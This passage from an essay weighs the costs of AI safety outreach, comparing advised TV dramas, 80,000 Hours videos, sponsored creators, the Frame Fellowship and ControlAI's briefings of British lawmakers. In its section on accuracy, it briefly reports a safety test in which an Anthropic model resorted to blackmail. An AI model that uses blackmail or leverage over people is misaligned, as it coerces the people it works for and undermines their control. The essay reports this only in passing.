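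Estimates that include belief come from people who were asked to watch or read something. Wilson reports that 79 per cent of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after a three-minute presentation. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory commented under the forum article that its media items changed the minds of 22 per cent of people, or about 1.8 million. Together with the Observatory's estimate of 254 minutes of attention per dollar, this implies a cost of two to four cents per person. But the total relies on newspaper circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high, and on how often people change their answers in a survey. Paid participants who have to read an article are more attentive than newspaper readers who skip past it.

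Trazzi objects that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), he compares two videos that invited viewers to email their representatives through a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. One, by a small channel called Siliconversations, was entirely about sending the email. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The other, by Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views and led to far fewer emails.

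By comparison, the HIV storyline in *The Bold and the Beautiful* drew about one call for every 1,100 viewers. The two audiences are very different, since Siliconversations viewers had chosen a video about AI, but the contrast still suggests that a clear request matters more than audience size. An adviser can rarely get such a request into a drama. Trazzi has an interest in the argument, since he thinks the original ranking undervalued his own work, but the difference in emails is too large to dismiss for that reason.

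### Paying for videos and training creators

Spending on direct outreach has grown quickly since 2025. The most detailed accounts come from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, which in December 2025 published the costs of its first two long videos. One retold *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. It cost about $160,000, including staff time, and had 8.9 million views. The other, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views.

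Each cost about as much as the grant in the drama example. The table makes the same assumptions for all of them, that 2 per cent of viewers change a belief and half of those keep the new one. It also includes *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd that won the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest. For the film's cost, the table uses the $20,000 prize, which Trazzi thinks was more than Shepherd spent.

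| Project | Cost | Views or viewers | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised drama, advice decisive | $170,000 | 5 million | $3.40 |
| Advised drama, one chance in ten | $170,000 | 5 million | $34 |
| *Writing Doom* | $20,000 | 507,000 | $3.90 |
| *AI 2027* video | $160,000 | 8.9 million | $1.80 |
| Grok video | $174,000 | 2.7 million | $6.40 |

The estimated cost of the direct projects is close to that of advising in the best case and well below that of advising in the more cautious case. The direct projects do much better on the last term of the formula, because the video would not have existed without the spending. That term is still slightly below 100 per cent, because the BBC World Service also made a popular video about *AI 2027*, and some people who watched one would otherwise have found the other.

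The figures for direct outreach look better than they should for three reasons. First, view counts can include the same person more than once, and the average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted only about ten minutes. Second, the 2 per cent is an assumption, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges having no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. Third, the figures come from successful videos. The organisation had expected its first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and at 50,000 the cost per person would have been $320. *Writing Doom* won a prize, so its figures are not typical of short films, just as *WarGames* is not typical of thrillers.

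A group can pay a creator who already has an audience instead of making its own videos. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a scheme for online creators and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it. Two months of that spending would exceed the institute's grant to Hollywood, Health & Society.

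Fellowships train creators instead. Chen and Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, and its first eight-week course, from January to March 2026, took 11 of more than 150 applicants. Frame Fellowship's *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views. The *AI 2027* video alone had more views, but the creators will go on working, and 60 per cent of them received further funding or contracts. A fellow's appeal brought more than 200 people to a protest outside AI companies. Frame's review doesn't give the programme's cost or any measure of viewers' beliefs. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists a second group of 14 creators, chosen from hundreds of applicants.

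### Going straight to lawmakers

A group that wants a law can brief lawmakers directly instead of trying to change public opinion first. ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs then support its campaign. Supporters sign a statement that describes superintelligence as a security threat and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 members of the British parliament and the devolved legislatures signed in sixteen months, and that about three staff worked on the briefings. If each staff member cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess, a signature cost about $3,200. The same money would persuade 94 television viewers at $34 each, but a group that wants a law passed would probably prefer the lawmaker's signature.

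Emails from the public contributed much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between five and ten signatures. This weakens Trazzi's argument a little, because the emails he counts are also only an intermediate step toward the result that matters. Emails may still help if lawmakers take a briefing more seriously after hearing from voters.

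The authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they chose the eight campaigns they compare it with. They disclose the conflict of interest, and the number of signatures is easy to check. But a politician risks little by signing, and the lawmakers who agree first are probably the easiest to convince. When the authors wrote in May 2026, an amendment that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems had not come up for consideration. During the same period, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI.

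### What the sums leave out

The cost per person doesn't measure what people come to believe. A group that makes its own video controls every line, while an adviser can only make suggestions and a sponsor has a degree of control between the two. ControlAI sponsored Hank Green's SciShow, but Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

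Direct outreach does not guarantee accuracy either. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, made a video about the test in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. His channel was one of the top two in Abramovitch's ranking, so counting minutes can reward the kind of exaggeration that advisers try to remove from films.

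Films are also slow. The 80,000 Hours videos took 9 and 11 weeks to make, whereas *Artificial*, which is about events in November 2023, will reach cinemas in December 2026. Television can be quicker: the "Killer Robots" episode of *Madam Secretary* aired four months after its writers met Human Rights Watch. If an adviser explains the latest safety test to a film's writer, it may be out of date by the premiere. The idea that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone will stay relevant longer, and a successful film can reach new viewers for decades.

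The best reason to pay more for drama is its audience. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to the same channels, so a new video often reaches people who have already heard the argument. A hospital drama reaches millions who would never click on such a video. If those viewers are easier to persuade because the subject is new to them, drama could change the beliefs of a larger share of its audience than YouTube videos do. A sponsored episode of a general science show offers some of the same advantage without the wait, though its viewers already like science.

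The formula also counts only the people a story persuades, leaving out those whom expert advice keeps from being misled. If an expert removes a false claim that would have misled 2 per cent of 5 million viewers, and half of those would have gone on believing it, the advice prevents 50,000 mistaken beliefs at the same $3.40 or $34 each. The chance that the advice makes the difference is probably higher here, because filmmakers readily fix plain errors that don't affect the plot. A YouTube video can correct the claim only for the few people who watch both the video and the film.

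Any of these efforts can backfire if the public sees them as propaganda. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' low opinion of the technology. The industry's supporters appear to be paying influencers too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid for posts that mostly supported the AI industry, usually without disclosing it.

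Viewers can judge a sponsored video more easily if the creator names the sponsor, but they rarely learn who advised on a drama. That may make the drama's message more persuasive, but it would also make a newspaper report that a campaign group had paid to shape a popular series more damaging. An AI safety group could reduce this risk by adding each production it has advised to a public list as soon as it airs.
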